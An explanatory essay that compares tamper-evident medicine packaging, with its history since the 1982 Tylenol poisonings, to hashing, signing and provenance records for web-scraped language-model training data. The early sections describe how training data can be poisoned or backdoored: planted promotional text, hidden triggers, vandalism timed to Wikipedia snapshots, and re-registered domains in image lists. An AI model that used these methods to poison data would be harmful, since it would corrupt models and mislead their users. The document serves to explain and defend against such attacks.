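# Tamper evidence and provenance for web-scraped training data

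## What would it mean for training data to be tamper-evident?

Training data would be tamper-evident if it came with records and checks that let a developer see that someone had interfered with a text, even if nothing stopped the interference. The idea comes from packaging. A stranger can still open a tamper-evident package, but not without leaving a sign that the buyer can see. American law has required such packaging for most non-prescription medicines since 1982, when seven people died after taking Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide. For training data, tamper evidence is one possible answer to data poisoning, in which someone deliberately places material in the data to make the trained model do what they want or perform worse. Large language models are exposed to this because most of their training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

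Some poisoned training data affects a model's behaviour all the time. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, mixed short exchanges praising one company over a rival (Citroën over Renault, for example) into the training text of small models. Immediately after this training, the models leaned towards the praised company. A backdoor is harder to notice because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, give the example of software that watches a network for intruders. An attacker who has poisoned its training data can get past it every time by putting a hidden mark in his own traffic. Ordinary tests don't contain the mark, so they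 don't reveal the backdoor.

### From a web page to a model

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace how a page of nonsense got from a website into a public training dataset in early 2025. The page came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers (software that fetches web pages automatically by following links) in an endless maze of machine-generated pages. The text superficially resembles English. One sentence included "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". At this first step, the publisher, here the developer of Nepenthes, held the data and alone decided what the server would send.

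The crawler that fetched the maze page belonged to Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies a large sample of the web every month and gives the copies away. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes before compression. A single crawl takes about two weeks. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the August crawl reached 40.2 million hosts, and that the organisation published the raw server responses alongside much smaller files of metadata and extracted text. Once the crawler had captured the maze page, the archive held a second copy that the publisher could not control.

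Almost nobody trains a model on a raw crawl. Dataset builders first run it through a curation pipeline, a series of steps that extracts the main text from each page, identifies its language, filters pages by rules of thumb about quality and removes near-duplicates. Some pipelines also use a trained classifier to score each page. The maze page went through the pipeline for FineWeb, a dataset that Hugging Face makes from Common Crawl's archives. The language filter rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985. Zhang and colleagues searched two of FineWeb's monthly crawls, more than 443 million documents, for the 36 maze pages that Common Crawl had captured in those months, and found one. Its timestamp matched the archive's to the second, so both copies came from the same visit.

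The last holder is the developer who downloads FineWeb and trains a model on it. The trail that Zhang and colleagues followed stops before that point. An outsider could not trace the data at all if it came through a commercial crawler, including those run by AI companies, because the operators do not publish what they fetch or store.

Each party controls only part of this path. As Graf and colleagues point out, site owners decide who can write on their pages. Common Crawl or the developer controls the crawling, and the developer controls the curation. Extraction also strips out menus and page code, so the document in the dataset differs from the page in the archive even when everyone has behaved honestly.

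Many image datasets are distributed differently, in a way that leaves a longer gap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes collections whose maintainers publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, because storage costs, privacy and copyright keep them from distributing the pictures. Every developer must download the pictures again, perhaps years later, usually with a tool that a third party wrote. The developer trusts the maintainer to give everyone the same list, the tool to fetch the pictures faithfully, and each website to send the picture that the maintainer saw. The last assumption is the weakest, because a website can change owners.

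### What a seal is for

A tamper-proof package would be one that nobody could get into, and no such package exists. A tamper-resistant package is hard to get into. A tamper-evident package may be easy to open, but it is hard to open without leaving a visible trace, so it protects only people who notice the trace. The US Food and Drug Administration had used the term "tamper-resistant" since 1982 but dropped it in *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998). The old term drew attention to the strength of the package, and the agency wanted buyers to look for signs of opening.

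The same holds for data. Two of the older image datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, both collections of faces, came with the means to check every picture. They found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could make the check. Software does have an advantage over a shopper, because it inspects every item once someone has written the check and switched it on.

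The usual seal for data is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. A toy version shows the principle. Give each letter its place in the alphabet (a = 1, b = 2 and so on) and add up the letters of a piece of medical advice:

- "take with milk" gives 37 + 60 + 45 = 142
- "take with food" gives 37 + 60 + 40 = 137

In this example, changing one word changes the fingerprint, so someone who wrote down 142 last year can tell that today's text is different without having kept the original. But this toy fingerprint is too weak to use, because "take with glue" also comes to 142. Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, produce a much longer fingerprint and are designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second text that matches it. A harmless edit, such as an extra space, changes the fingerprint just as a poisoned sentence does.

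A hash must be kept where an intruder can't change it. If the pharmacist who wrote "take with milk" posts the hash on the same page as the advice, an intruder who rewrites the advice can replace the hash too. A digital signature addresses this problem. The pharmacist's computer combines the hash with a secret key, a long number that only she holds, to produce the signature, which anyone can check against a matching public key. An intruder can calculate a new hash, but he can't produce a valid signature unless he steals the key, in which case his signatures are indistinguishable from hers.

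These tools establish the integrity of data and help establish its provenance, but neither shows that the data is true. Integrity means that the data is the same, bit for bit, as at some earlier recorded moment. Provenance is the record of who made the data, when, and what anyone has done to it since. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with American and allied partner agencies, quotes a broader definition of integrity that includes provenance, and keeps the narrow sense for data in transit. It recommends signing the original version of a dataset, having each person who changes it sign the change, and keeping the entries in a ledger that people can add to but not delete from. A developer who did all this could reconstruct the full history of a document and still not know whether it was correct. The agencies make the same point about content credentials,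 a kind of signed label for media files, which give context about where a file came from but cannot by themselves settle whether its content is true.

### Altered after vouching, or poisoned at the source

A seal can reveal a change made after someone applied it, but not what was inside at that moment. If a factory put cyanide in its own capsules and then sealed the packages, the seals would still be intact.

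This distinction separates two kinds of poisoned training data. In one, someone changes data after a curator, editor or annotator has vouched for it by checking or listing it. The image lists are the plainest example. The maintainer saw a harmless picture at an address, but by the time a developer fetches it, someone else owns the address and serves a different picture. If the maintainer recorded a hash of the original, the developer's software will find that the new picture's hash doesn't match and can discard the picture. Carlini and colleagues call this perfect protection against such a swap, which seems right as long as the list of hashes is itself trustworthy.

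In the other case, the data was poisoned at the source. It was harmful when its author first published it, so there is no later change to detect. The Nepenthes page is close to this, although it was meant to waste a crawler's time and any effect on a model would be a side effect. The server sent nonsense, the crawler stored it, and one copy passed the filters. Common Crawl records a hash for the pages it stores, and Zhang and colleagues checked later captures from the same maze against those hashes before experimenting on them. A match shows only that the nonsense has not changed since Common Crawl stored it.

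A seal can reveal only changes made after it is applied. Wikipedia publishes snapshots, complete copies of its articles, twice a month, and developers train on those copies. Carlini and colleagues noticed that a vandal could change an article just before it was copied. Editors might repair the live article within minutes, but the snapshot would permanently keep the vandalized version. This is data altered after vouching, because editors had looked after the article for years. A hash of the finished snapshot would still match, because it would be computed after the vandal's edit. Only a comparison with the version that editors had last accepted would expose the change.

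An ordinary web crawl doesn't allow even that comparison. The NSA and its partners observe that such datasets have no trusted curator who could spot a malicious edit, and no original curated view to hash. Common Crawl can seal its archive at the moment of capture, which is worth doing because it covers every later step up to the training run, but it doesn't cover anything that happened on the web beforehand. Crawled pages make up most of the text used to train language models. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies all of FineWeb and 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, another large public corpus. Dealing with poison in those pages requires other methods, such as knowing who the publisher is, examining the text, or trusting a claim only when many unconnected sites repeat it. All of these involve judgement, so a determined attacker can try to fool them in ways that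 wouldn't work against a hash.

### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Web-scraped training data resembles medicine in its chain of custody. A bottle of painkillers passes through warehouses, lorries and shops before anyone swallows a pill, and a web page passes through at least as many hands. Neither the drug maker nor the dataset builder knows who will tamper with the product or at what point along the way. Shoppers can't test the pills because they have no laboratory, and Reese and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can practically vet all the outside data and models it relies on. Testing the finished model doesn't help much, since a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears and a language model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all.

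The comparison is weakest at the start of the chain. Medicines come from an identifiable factory with a legal duty to make the right thing, and the seal preserves the condition in which they left it. The web has no equivalent starting point. Carlini and colleagues write that no trusted "golden" snapshot exists for a general crawl, and that any notion of which domains to trust is ad hoc at best. If anyone could apply a seal when publishing data, an attacker could too.

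Web content also changes for legitimate reasons, as when a website resizes a picture, compresses it again or uploads a sharper version. Carlini and colleagues took an image dataset whose original pictures someone had saved in 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, and 1.8 million of those no longer matched their original hash. The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had bought domains to poison the dataset and found no attack. A check that rejected every picture whose hash had changed would therefore have raised 1.8 million alarms with no known attack behind any of them, and left the developer with a third of the dataset. Developers would soon ignore a check whose alarms kept turning out to be harmless.

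Training data has no agreed specification like the one a chemist can use to check a drug capsule, and dataset builders disagree widely about which text is worth keeping. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the pipelines behind three public datasets and ran genuine technical documentation from open-source software projects through them. The pipeline for C4, an older web corpus, kept 55.3% of the documents, while FineWeb's kept 0.3% and DCLM-baseline's kept 0.2%. From a sample of text that FineWeb had already accepted, C4's pipeline kept 79.6% and DCLM-baseline's kept only 1.2%. These filters were designed to select good prose or useful pages, not to detect an attacker's text, so a document isn't suspect just because one of them rejects it. Data that nobody has tampered with can also produce something that works like a backdoor, which tamper evidence would not reveal. Reese and colleagues describe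 image models that learn to connect cows with grass because most photographs of cows have grass in them. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a trigger they had planted themselves.

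## What changed after the Tylenol poisonings of 1982?

On September 30, 1982, the medical examiner of Cook County, Illinois, reported that people in the Chicago area had died of cyanide poisoning after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol, a painkiller that came in capsules. By October 1, seven people had died. McNeil Consumer Products, the Johnson & Johnson company that made Tylenol, withdrew two batches nationwide and all Extra-Strength capsules in greater Chicago.

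The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that someone had most likely taken packages from shops, poisoned the capsules and put the packages back on the shelves. Its commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, explained the reasoning to a congressional subcommittee on October 15, in testimony preserved in a committee file of the Alaska State Legislature (1983). The poisoned capsules came from two factories, in Pennsylvania and Texas, which had made them in three different months, yet all the deaths occurred in one area within three days. One victim's bottle held both Regular and Extra-Strength capsules, although the factories made the two kinds in physically separate processes, and only the Extra-Strength ones contained cyanide. FDA chemists found that a gelatin capsule starts to deteriorate six or seven days after cyanide touches it. The Chicago capsules were only beginning to deteriorate, although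 McNeil had shipped two of the three batches to the area in mid-August.

The poisoned capsules came in a snap-top plastic bottle with cotton wadding in its neck, inside a cardboard carton, and neither bottle nor carton had a seal. This packaging met every FDA requirement of the time. Drug containers had to protect their contents from foreseeable causes of contamination in storage and use, but the FDA had never meant that to include tampering, which had been uncommon and sporadic. Investigators later used batch numbers and shipping dates to work out roughly when the tampering had happened. The medicine therefore had useful provenance records, but buyers had no easy way to check its integrity.

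On October 4 the FDA heard of a man in Oroville, California, who had fallen ill after taking Tylenol. He recovered, but his capsules contained strychnine, and the next day McNeil told retailers nationwide to withdraw all Tylenol capsules, including Regular Strength. By the usual account, the recall covered about 31 million bottles worth more than $100 million. According to commonly quoted estimates, Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from about 35% before the poisonings to 8% soon after. Tylenol regained most of the lost share within about a year.

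By early November, the FDA and other agencies had tested 1.7 million capsules. They found no cyanide outside the Chicago area and one poisoned bottle within it that had not already killed someone. Finding that bottle may well have saved a life, but the testing took more than 1,100 FDA field staff and a chemical analysis of each capsule, and nobody could protect the public that way permanently.

### Five weeks to a national rule

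Local politicians acted first. On October 4, Cook County approved an ordinance requiring sealed containers for all non-prescription drugs, and a similar proposal soon went before Chicago's city council. On October 5, the federal health secretary, Richard Schweiker, told the FDA to start drafting a national rule.

The FDA had already asked the Proprietary Association, which represented makers of non-prescription drugs, to set up a task force. A technical committee of industry experts met on October 7 and 11 and agreed on a definition of tamper-resistant packaging. The association's board recommended a standard based on that definition, and the FDA adopted much of it. The final rule appeared on November 5, five weeks after the first reports of deaths. The Christian Science Monitor's *US revises package rules for over-the-counter drugs* (1982) noted that the pharmaceutical industry backed the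 rule.

To move that fast, the FDA skipped the usual step of publishing a proposal and inviting comments before making a rule final. It argued that news coverage of each incident made another one more likely. It could also expect cooperation, because the manufacturers badly needed to regain customers' trust, and it predicted that many would change their packages before the deadlines.

### What the rule required

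The Alaska State Legislature kept the text of the rule in the same file. Its main part became section 211.132 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It defined a tamper-resistant package as one with "an indicator or barrier to entry" which, if broken or missing, "can reasonably be expected to provide visible evidence to consumers" that someone had tampered with it. A sign that only a laboratory could detect did not qualify, and the package did not have to be hard to open.

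The FDA listed eleven technologies that could meet the definition, including shrink bands around the neck of a bottle, foil seals under the cap, blister packs, and caps that break when first opened. Manufacturers could use other methods if they worked, but even a seal of a listed type could not be faulty or unsuited to the product.

The barrier also had to be distinctive, either by design or because it carried an identifying mark. Otherwise someone could peel off a strip of clear tape, poison the contents and apply new tape from any stationery shop. A barrier made from such ordinary material therefore needed a pattern or logo that a tamperer couldn't easily copy. The pattern or logo worked roughly like a digital signature on a hash, which prevents someone who alters a file from simply replacing the hash with a new one.

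A seal also doesn't protect buyers who don't know it should be there, because a bottle whose shrink band has been completely removed looks like one that never had a band. The FDA therefore required a prominent statement telling buyers which feature to look for. The statement had to be placed where it would remain intact if the feature was broken or missing, so it couldn't be printed on a tear-off band. The agency later offered a model sentence: "For your protection, this bottle has an imprinted seal around the neck."

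The FDA required the label because of its experience with eye products. It had required seals on them since 1972, because people had been using them in shops and putting them back on the shelf, but it had not required a label pointing out the seal. By November 1982 it knew of several recent incidents in which someone might have tampered with these sealed products and injured the buyers. The evidence was suggestive at best, since the FDA wrote only that the products "may have been" adulterated. Still, adding a label cost little when the manufacturer already had to provide the seal.

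Packaging machines were often built to order and could take months to arrive, so the FDA staggered the deadlines:

- **February 7, 1983:** capsules, liquids and most other covered products needed a tamper-resistant package if the manufacturer packed them on or after this date.
- **May 5, 1983:** the requirement extended to newly packed tablets and suppositories, and all newly packed products needed the distinctive barrier and the label.
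- **February 6, 1984:** shops could no longer sell older stock without tamper-resistant packaging, although that stock still didn't need a distinctive barrier or a label.

Tablets could have a later deadline because they are harder to poison without leaving a visible mark. If there had been a single early deadline, every company would have competed for the same scarce packaging machines, and capsule makers might have lost out to tablet makers, even though capsules carried more risk.

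The FDA exempted skin products, toothpaste and insulin, reasoning that tampering was less likely or would do less harm, and later exempted lozenges. The requirements did cover some cosmetics, including mouthwash, because people usually swallow a little of it and someone had recently put acid in a bottle before it was sold. A parallel rule covered contact lens solutions. Manufacturers could petition for an exemption by showing that the requirements were unnecessary or impossible to meet, but the FDA expected to grant few.

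### Why the rule was national, and why it left out food

The FDA declared that its rule overrode any state or local requirement on packaging, labels or deadlines that was not identical. Cook County had acted within days of the deaths, and the FDA acknowledged that local governments had an interest in protecting their residents, but it objected to what would happen if many of them acted separately.

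If one city had accepted only foil seals and another only shrink bands, a manufacturer would have had to run separate packaging and distribution systems or stop selling in one of the cities, leaving its residents with fewer medicines and probably higher prices. If a large state had insisted on one technology, manufacturers might have adopted it everywhere, even if it wasn't the best available, and they would all have been trying to buy the same machines. Even a local rule that only set an earlier deadline could have diverted effort from the national changeover. These arguments are persuasive for a product that one factory ships to the whole country, but they depend on the national rule being good enough, since it also prevented cities from trying something stricter.

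The reason for leaving out food is less clear, because the FDA gave none when it issued the rule. The omission probably had less to do with any difference in risk than with the rule's origins. The emergency had involved medicines, a drug-industry committee had devised the standard, and the agency relied on its powers over drug manufacturing, drug purity and cosmetics. If the amount of mouthwash people swallow justifies a seal, the same reasoning would seem to apply to baby food. Hamm (1983), in *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation*, reported that the agency had no plans to extend the rule. In 1998 the FDA confirmed that it did not cover vitamins and other dietary supplements, even those sold in the kind of capsule that had caused the most trouble.

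Criminal law was broader. Pharmacy Times' *Changes in the Law Result from OTC Drug Product Tampering* explains that the Federal Anti-Tampering Act, which Congress passed in 1983, made it a federal offence to tamper with any type of consumer product. States were working on their own laws. Alaska's bill covered food, drugs and cosmetics, and one senator suggested that it should define "tamper". An existing statute in the Alaska State Legislature's file defined it as interfering or meddling with something improperly, or making "unwarranted alterations to its existing condition". Like a seal, that definition works against a stranger who opens a bottle in a shop, but hardly against a manufacturer who puts poison in the capsules to begin with.

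### The trouble with capsules

Despite the packaging rule, three people died in 1986 from poisoned non-prescription drugs. Stella Nickell killed two of them by putting cyanide in capsules of Excedrin, another painkiller. According to Pharmacy Times, she killed her husband for insurance money and tampered with other packages to make his death look like part of a random poisoning. A stranger bought one of those packages and died. In 1988 Nickell became the first person sentenced under the federal law and received two 90-year terms.

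In a 1994 proposal, the FDA reviewed the cases and reported that every known death from a contaminated non-prescription drug had involved a two-piece hard gelatin capsule. One half of the capsule slides over the other, so a person can pull them apart, replace the powder and push them back together. The 1982 rule had put capsules in the group with the earliest deadline but otherwise treated them like the other products it covered.

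In February 1989 the FDA amended the rule. From February 2, 1990, hard capsules had to come in packages with at least two tamper-resistant features, such as a foil seal under the cap and a shrink band around it. If the capsule itself was sealed, one feature on the package was enough. The FDA reasoned that a second feature would make a buyer more likely to notice tampering. It helps when the buyer overlooks one sign but might notice another, though much less when the buyer doesn't look at all or the tamperer can replace both seals.

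Some seals had become easy to replace. Hamm recorded that the FDA had already ruled out cellulose bands, which shrink as they dry, in 1983 in the form manufacturers were then making. *CPG Sec. 450.500* (1992), the FDA's guide to how it would enforce the rule, explained that the way to remove and reapply such bands had become widely known. The FDA no longer accepted tinted wrappers as distinctive, because the public might be able to get the same material. It also rejected the existing versions of tape seals and glued cartons, both of which it had listed as suitable in 1982, because people could open and reseal them without leaving a trace. It objected to warnings printed on bottle caps where a tamperer could swap the cap for a plain one. A seal that was good enough when the FDA approved it could become inadequate as attackers learnt more, which is much the same reason cryptographers retire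 old hash functions.

In February 1991, two people in Washington State died and a third became gravely ill after taking counterfeit capsules containing cyanide, which someone had substituted for Sudafed, a cold remedy. The genuine package met the FDA's standard, and the substitution left conspicuous signs that the victims did not act on. Real Sudafed capsules had a blue gelatin band sealing the joint. The tamperer did not need to break and repair that seal because he or she used different capsules, which had no band.

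By 1994 fewer than 50 non-prescription products still came in hard capsules, and manufacturers already sealed between 75% and 90% of them. The FDA still proposed requiring seals on them all. Some commenters saw little benefit in that, given how few unsealed products remained. The FDA replied in its final rule of November 1998 that a tamperer could substitute capsules from those products for sealed capsules that looked similar. Sealing the rest would therefore also protect buyers of the brands that were already sealed. The argument is plausible, though a poisoner could presumably still have bought empty capsules or emptied vitamin capsules, which the rule did not cover.

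Under the 1998 rule, manufacturers had to seal every hard capsule they shipped from November 4, 1999, for example with a gelatin band or by welding the two halves with sound waves. Besides the seal, the package needed only one tamper-evident feature. Packaging World had reported that the manufacturers' association, by then called the Nonprescription Drug Manufacturers Association, supported mandatory sealing. The FDA also clarified that the label had to name every feature used to comply, including the capsule seal. Some companies had named only the outer one, so a buyer who opened the carton at home might not know that the bottle or capsule should also be sealed.

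### A new name, and two rejected ideas

The same rule replaced the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident". The FDA worried that the old term would lead buyers to trust the package and stop checking it. The definition, which had been based on visible evidence of tampering since 1982, hardly changed. Manufacturers did not have to print the new term, but they had to remove the old one by November 6, 2000.

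Most commenters supported the change. A few thought buyers would never notice it, and one feared that the term "tamper-evident" would create its own false confidence by suggesting that any tampering would be obvious. Another accused the FDA of shifting the burden from the drug industry to "unsuspecting sick and poor consumers". The FDA denied this, pointing out that manufacturers would have to seal more capsules, but it did say that buyers must take some responsibility for protecting themselves. It also rejected a suggestion that packages be made truly tamper-resistant, because elderly and disabled people would struggle to open their medicine.

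After the Sudafed deaths, the FDA considered the alternatives of banning hard capsules from open sale or at least keeping them behind the pharmacy counter. It decided that capsules were too useful to lose, because many people find them easier to swallow than tablets, some drugs don't survive being pressed into a tablet, and capsules can hold coated beads that release a drug slowly. Keeping them behind the counter would make it harder for shoppers to compare products, and shops with little space there might stock fewer of them. Much of this reasoning came from a position paper by the manufacturers' association, which had an interest in the outcome, although its pharmaceutical points are reasonable.

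The agency's other argument, that a ban might make people think the threat had gone and stop checking other products, was weaker. When four commenters made the same objection to sealed capsules, the FDA answered that a greater sense of security might be justified because the seals would make people safer. The same answer applies to a ban, which would also have made people safer, at least from poisoned capsules.

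The FDA also declined to set measurable performance standards, although there was an American precedent for them. Hamm described how makers of child-resistant closures had to put them through prescribed tests before calling them child-resistant. The tamper-resistance rule had no such test, so whether a package gave "visible evidence" was a matter of opinion. In a consumer focus group that Hamm cited, one person looking at a bottle with a seal over its mouth wanted a shrink band as well, while another thought any extra wrapping would be unnecessary.

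In 1982 the FDA had been in too much of a hurry to develop a test. In its 1994 proposal, it suggested showing people a package that someone had tampered with and measuring how likely they were to recognise the signs within a set time. For a product bought mainly by the elderly, the test could use elderly people. The FDA thought developing such a test would be challenging but not impossible. Three of the five comments it received on the idea were in favour.

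Four years later, the FDA dropped the plan. It said that fixed standards might rank the available technologies prematurely, and that a general requirement left companies free to invent better ones. That is a fair reason to be careful about prescribing a particular seal, but the proposed test would have measured what buyers noticed and left the design open. The freedom to invent also hadn't produced much by then, since the FDA had noted in its 1994 proposal that few new technologies had been added since 1982.

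## Did tamper-evident packaging work, and who paid for it?

Nobody knows how many lives tamper-evident packaging has saved. The evidence comes from poisonings that happened despite the seals, a few experiments with consumers, and laboratory attacks on security seals. It suggests that a seal makes tampering harder to hide but people often miss the signs. The costs are easier to estimate. The official figure in 1982 was a cent or two per package, although buyers may have paid more.

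### The signs on the Sudafed packages

Whoever tampered with the Sudafed packages in 1991 did it crudely. Besides the missing gelatin band, the FDA listed these signs in its 1994 proposal:

- Someone had cut the foil backing of the blister card.
- The lot number on the card did not match the one on the carton.
- The capsules were larger than real Sudafed capsules and had neither the company's logo nor the product's name on them.
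- They contained a yellowish powder, whereas the real ones held white granules.

Two people died despite these signs, some of which were much easier to use than others. Anyone who turned the card over could have seen the cut foil, but the lot numbers would have helped only a person who thought to compare them. The capsules' size and missing logo would have helped only a buyer who remembered what the real ones looked like, and the powder was hidden inside. For a first-time customer, the cut foil was probably the only useful warning.

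One commenter on the proposal wanted labels to tell buyers to compare lot numbers. The FDA declined because it worried that people given too much information might miss the essential message. The concern is reasonable, but as a result a sign of tampering can count as "visible evidence" even if hardly anyone knows to look for it.

The case shows that conspicuous evidence of tampering can fail, but not how often. A death leads to an investigation, but a shopper who notices cut foil and puts the package back may never tell anyone.

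### How often people notice

Experiments give a better idea of the failure rate. Iwaszkiewicz (1991), in *An Evaluation of Tamper-Resistant Packaging*, tampered with ordinary packages at home, using scissors, a craft knife, tweezers, sticky tape and superglue. He then showed 96 people in Michigan three packages each, some tampered with and some intact, and asked whether anyone had tampered with them. Each person answered before and after opening each package and gave a reason.

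For one package, he slit the printed shrink band on a bottle of ibuprofen and taped it together from the inside. Of the about 48 people who saw a bottle in this condition, 30 judged it intact before opening it, mostly because they saw no tears or because the band fitted snugly. Another eight said someone had tampered with it but gave a wrong reason, such as wrinkles from manufacturing. That leaves about ten who found the actual damage. All five kinds of seal he tested failed to some degree, and opening the package helped but did not solve the problem.

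The labels did not help much either. Only 26% of people noticed the message on the bottle that told them which seals to check, and 10% used it. The letters were three or four points high, about a third the size of ordinary book print. A glass jar did better. Its lid has a safety button that pops up when someone breaks the vacuum, with the instructions printed around it. 44% of people noticed that message and 34% used it, which suggests that instructions work better right next to the thing they describe.

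These people knew the question was about tampering, so shoppers in a hurry would probably do worse. Iwaszkiewicz also describes a 1989 experiment by Lisa Hewartson, in which consumers recognised intact packages fairly well but did very poorly on the ones she had tampered with. Some participants looked so hard that they mistook normal manufacturing variations for tampering. In the same year, 85% of people in a trade magazine's survey said they checked packages for signs of tampering. They may well have done so, but that doesn't mean they could recognise tampering when they saw it.

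Experts may not spot tampering any better than consumers do. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) describes a test by Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which looked for weaknesses in seals. An undergraduate student on the team quickly tampered with some food and drug products, using tools that anyone could get. The team then asked 72 tamper-detection specialists at a conference on security seals to pick out those products, and they did no better than random guessing. The test was brief, so I would put less weight on it than on the consumer experiments, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that buyers only need to pay more attention.

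The same team studied 244 seal designs, from plastic straps to electronic devices, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards. Defeating a seal meant removing it and putting back the original or a counterfeit without the inspector noticing. One practised person with simple tools could defeat half of the designs in 43 seconds or less, and all of them within about half an hour. The tools and supplies for a first attack typically cost $5. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it.

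Those numbers depend on how the team decided that an attack had worked, which Johnston explains in a companion article, *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals* (2006). The team devised 393 attacks and tried only 14% of them on the people who used or inspected the seals, half of those in rigorous blind tests. For another 52%, a demonstration or briefing convinced the users, and for the remaining 34% the team relied on its own judgement. Most of the seals were also meant for things like cargo and utility meters rather than medicines. But in a 2005 interview with Pharma Manufacturing, *Why Pharma's Anti-Tampering Strategies Don't Work*, Johnston said that his team had never seen effective tamper detection on a drug product.

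About 60% of the attacks had simple and cheap countermeasures, so he did not conclude that seals are useless. The countermeasures more often meant changing how people installed and inspected the seal than changing the seal itself. For example, inspectors could compare the seal in front of them with a genuine one, which a first-time buyer of Sudafed could not do.

Johnston also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret, such as a random number that the owner also knows, and erase it when someone opens the container. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of a break-in until someone inspects it, which gives the intruder time to repair the damage or fit a replacement. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder has nothing to repair, and a counterfeit fails unless he guesses the number, which is a 1 in 65,536 chance if the number is two bytes long. An inspector who has to report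 the number to headquarters also can't pretend to have checked the seal.

### What can be said about lives saved

The FDA wrote in 1998 that its original rule had reduced the risk significantly. It gave no figure and admitted that nobody could predict precisely how many lives the new requirement to seal capsules would save.

The known deaths, twelve between 1982 and 1991, are too few to show whether tamper-evident packaging worked. Fatal tampering was rare before 1982, so the years after a mass poisoning would probably have had fewer deaths even without seals. At about the same time, Congress also made tampering a federal crime, shoppers became warier, and manufacturers moved many products out of hard capsules. All the deaths involved hard capsules, so the move away from capsules may have saved more lives than the seals did.

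Seals may also have prevented poisonings without anyone recording it, by deterring a poisoner or leading a buyer to throw away a dangerous bottle. It's reasonable to think this happened at least occasionally, because in 1982 a poisoner could refill a Tylenol bottle without leaving a visible trace, and after 1983 he needed some skill or luck. But none of the evidence supports an estimate of how often.

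### What the seals cost

The FDA's cost estimate in 1982, which Hamm reproduces in her thesis, was a simple multiplication:

- 2 billion packages a year × 1 cent = $20 million a year
- 2 billion packages a year × 2 cents = $40 million a year

New labels would add a one-time cost of $5 million to $10 million. The FDA thought that 10% to 30% of packages already had a suitable seal, and excluding those would lower the estimate to between $14 million and $36 million a year. It also expected that many manufacturers would have added seals without a rule, so the rule was responsible for only part of the cost. The industry's trade body, the Proprietary Association, was more pessimistic and predicted that consumers would pay 2 to 10 cents more per package.

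In May 1983 Hamm sent questionnaires to 56 drug manufacturers and got 14 usable replies. The average company had bought four machines for a total of about $150,000. Six firms said their packaging lines now ran an average of 19% more slowly. Extra labour cost an average of 0.39 cents a package among the firms that gave enough detail. Seal prices varied a lot, with shrink bands costing from 0.6 to 5 cents.

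Four firms put a per-package figure on their machinery, and the average was 1.85 cents. Hamm thought this showed that the FDA had been wrong to call machinery costs insignificant. But her appendix shows how much that average depends on a single reply:

(6.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 4 = 1.85 cents

The 6.5-cent figure is the midpoint of one company's estimate of 6 to 7 cents, which covered only the first year. Without it, the average falls to 0.3 cents, and the FDA's view looks much more reasonable.

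Half of the responding companies said they would not pass their costs on to consumers. The companies that planned to raise prices expected increases of 7.5 cents a package on average, and as much as 15 cents. If all 2 billion packages had gone up by 7.5 cents, buyers would have paid an extra $150 million a year, several times the FDA's estimate. Hamm concluded that prices had risen by more than costs. That may be true on average, but a firm with the most expensive shrink bands and typical machinery and labour costs would have spent about 7 cents a package, so a 7.5-cent increase was not necessarily profiteering.

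She also checked the wholesale prices of twelve affected products, which rose by between 7% and 36%, or 13 to 57 cents a package, within a few months. This is weak evidence that seals caused the increases, because she did not compare these products with ones the rule left alone, and manufacturers had other reasons to raise prices. The survey's sample of fourteen companies was also small, the smallest manufacturers did not reply, and the 7.5 cents was what firms expected to charge.

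Later figures are just as uneven. Citeline's *Acceptable Tamper-Resistant Packaging* reports an August 1986 survey by the Proprietary Association on the cost of putting two protective features on every hard-capsule product. Large companies expected to spend $568,000 each in the first year, including equipment, and small ones $93,000. The total for the association's members was $26.4 million. The FDA added $93,000 for each of up to 100 small firms outside the association and arrived at nearly $36 million. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Cyanide, Tylenol and How Free Markets Make You Safer* gives a much bigger figure, $500 million for the whole industry's move to tamper-resistant packaging, and also attributes it to the association. That is more than twelve times the FDA's upper estimate for the first year. No breakdown is given, so the figure is better treated as a sign of how uncertain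 the total is than as a rival estimate.

The 1998 rule was cheaper because most capsules already had seals. In 1994 the FDA had assumed 12 products still needed a sealing machine, but commenters said there were at least 22, and the agency accepted their number. At $250,000 a machine, that came to $5.5 million. Replacing the words "tamper-resistant" on labels cost more, at about $10 million. The FDA estimated that 9,300 labels needed the change and that manufacturers would have reprinted about a fifth of them within two years anyway. Changing each of the rest would cost about $2,500 for a branded product or $850 for a store-brand product.

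Commenters also disagreed about how much sealing would raise prices. One predicted an increase of $1 to $2 a bottle, and another predicted 35 to 55 cents for a bottle of 100 capsules. The manufacturers' association had earlier told the FDA that some companies might face an extra cost of 50 to 80 cents per 1,000 capsules, or 5 to 8 cents for a bottle of 100. The FDA expected most prices to change little, though it accepted that products with very low sales might become noticeably more expensive.

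If saving a life is worth $5 million, a figure used here for illustration, sealing the last 22 capsule products would have paid for itself by preventing about one death in total. The 1982 rule would have needed to prevent between four and eight deaths every year to pay for itself, more than anyone would expect from the record before 1982. The case for that rule depends partly on its other benefits, such as avoiding nationwide panics and recalls.

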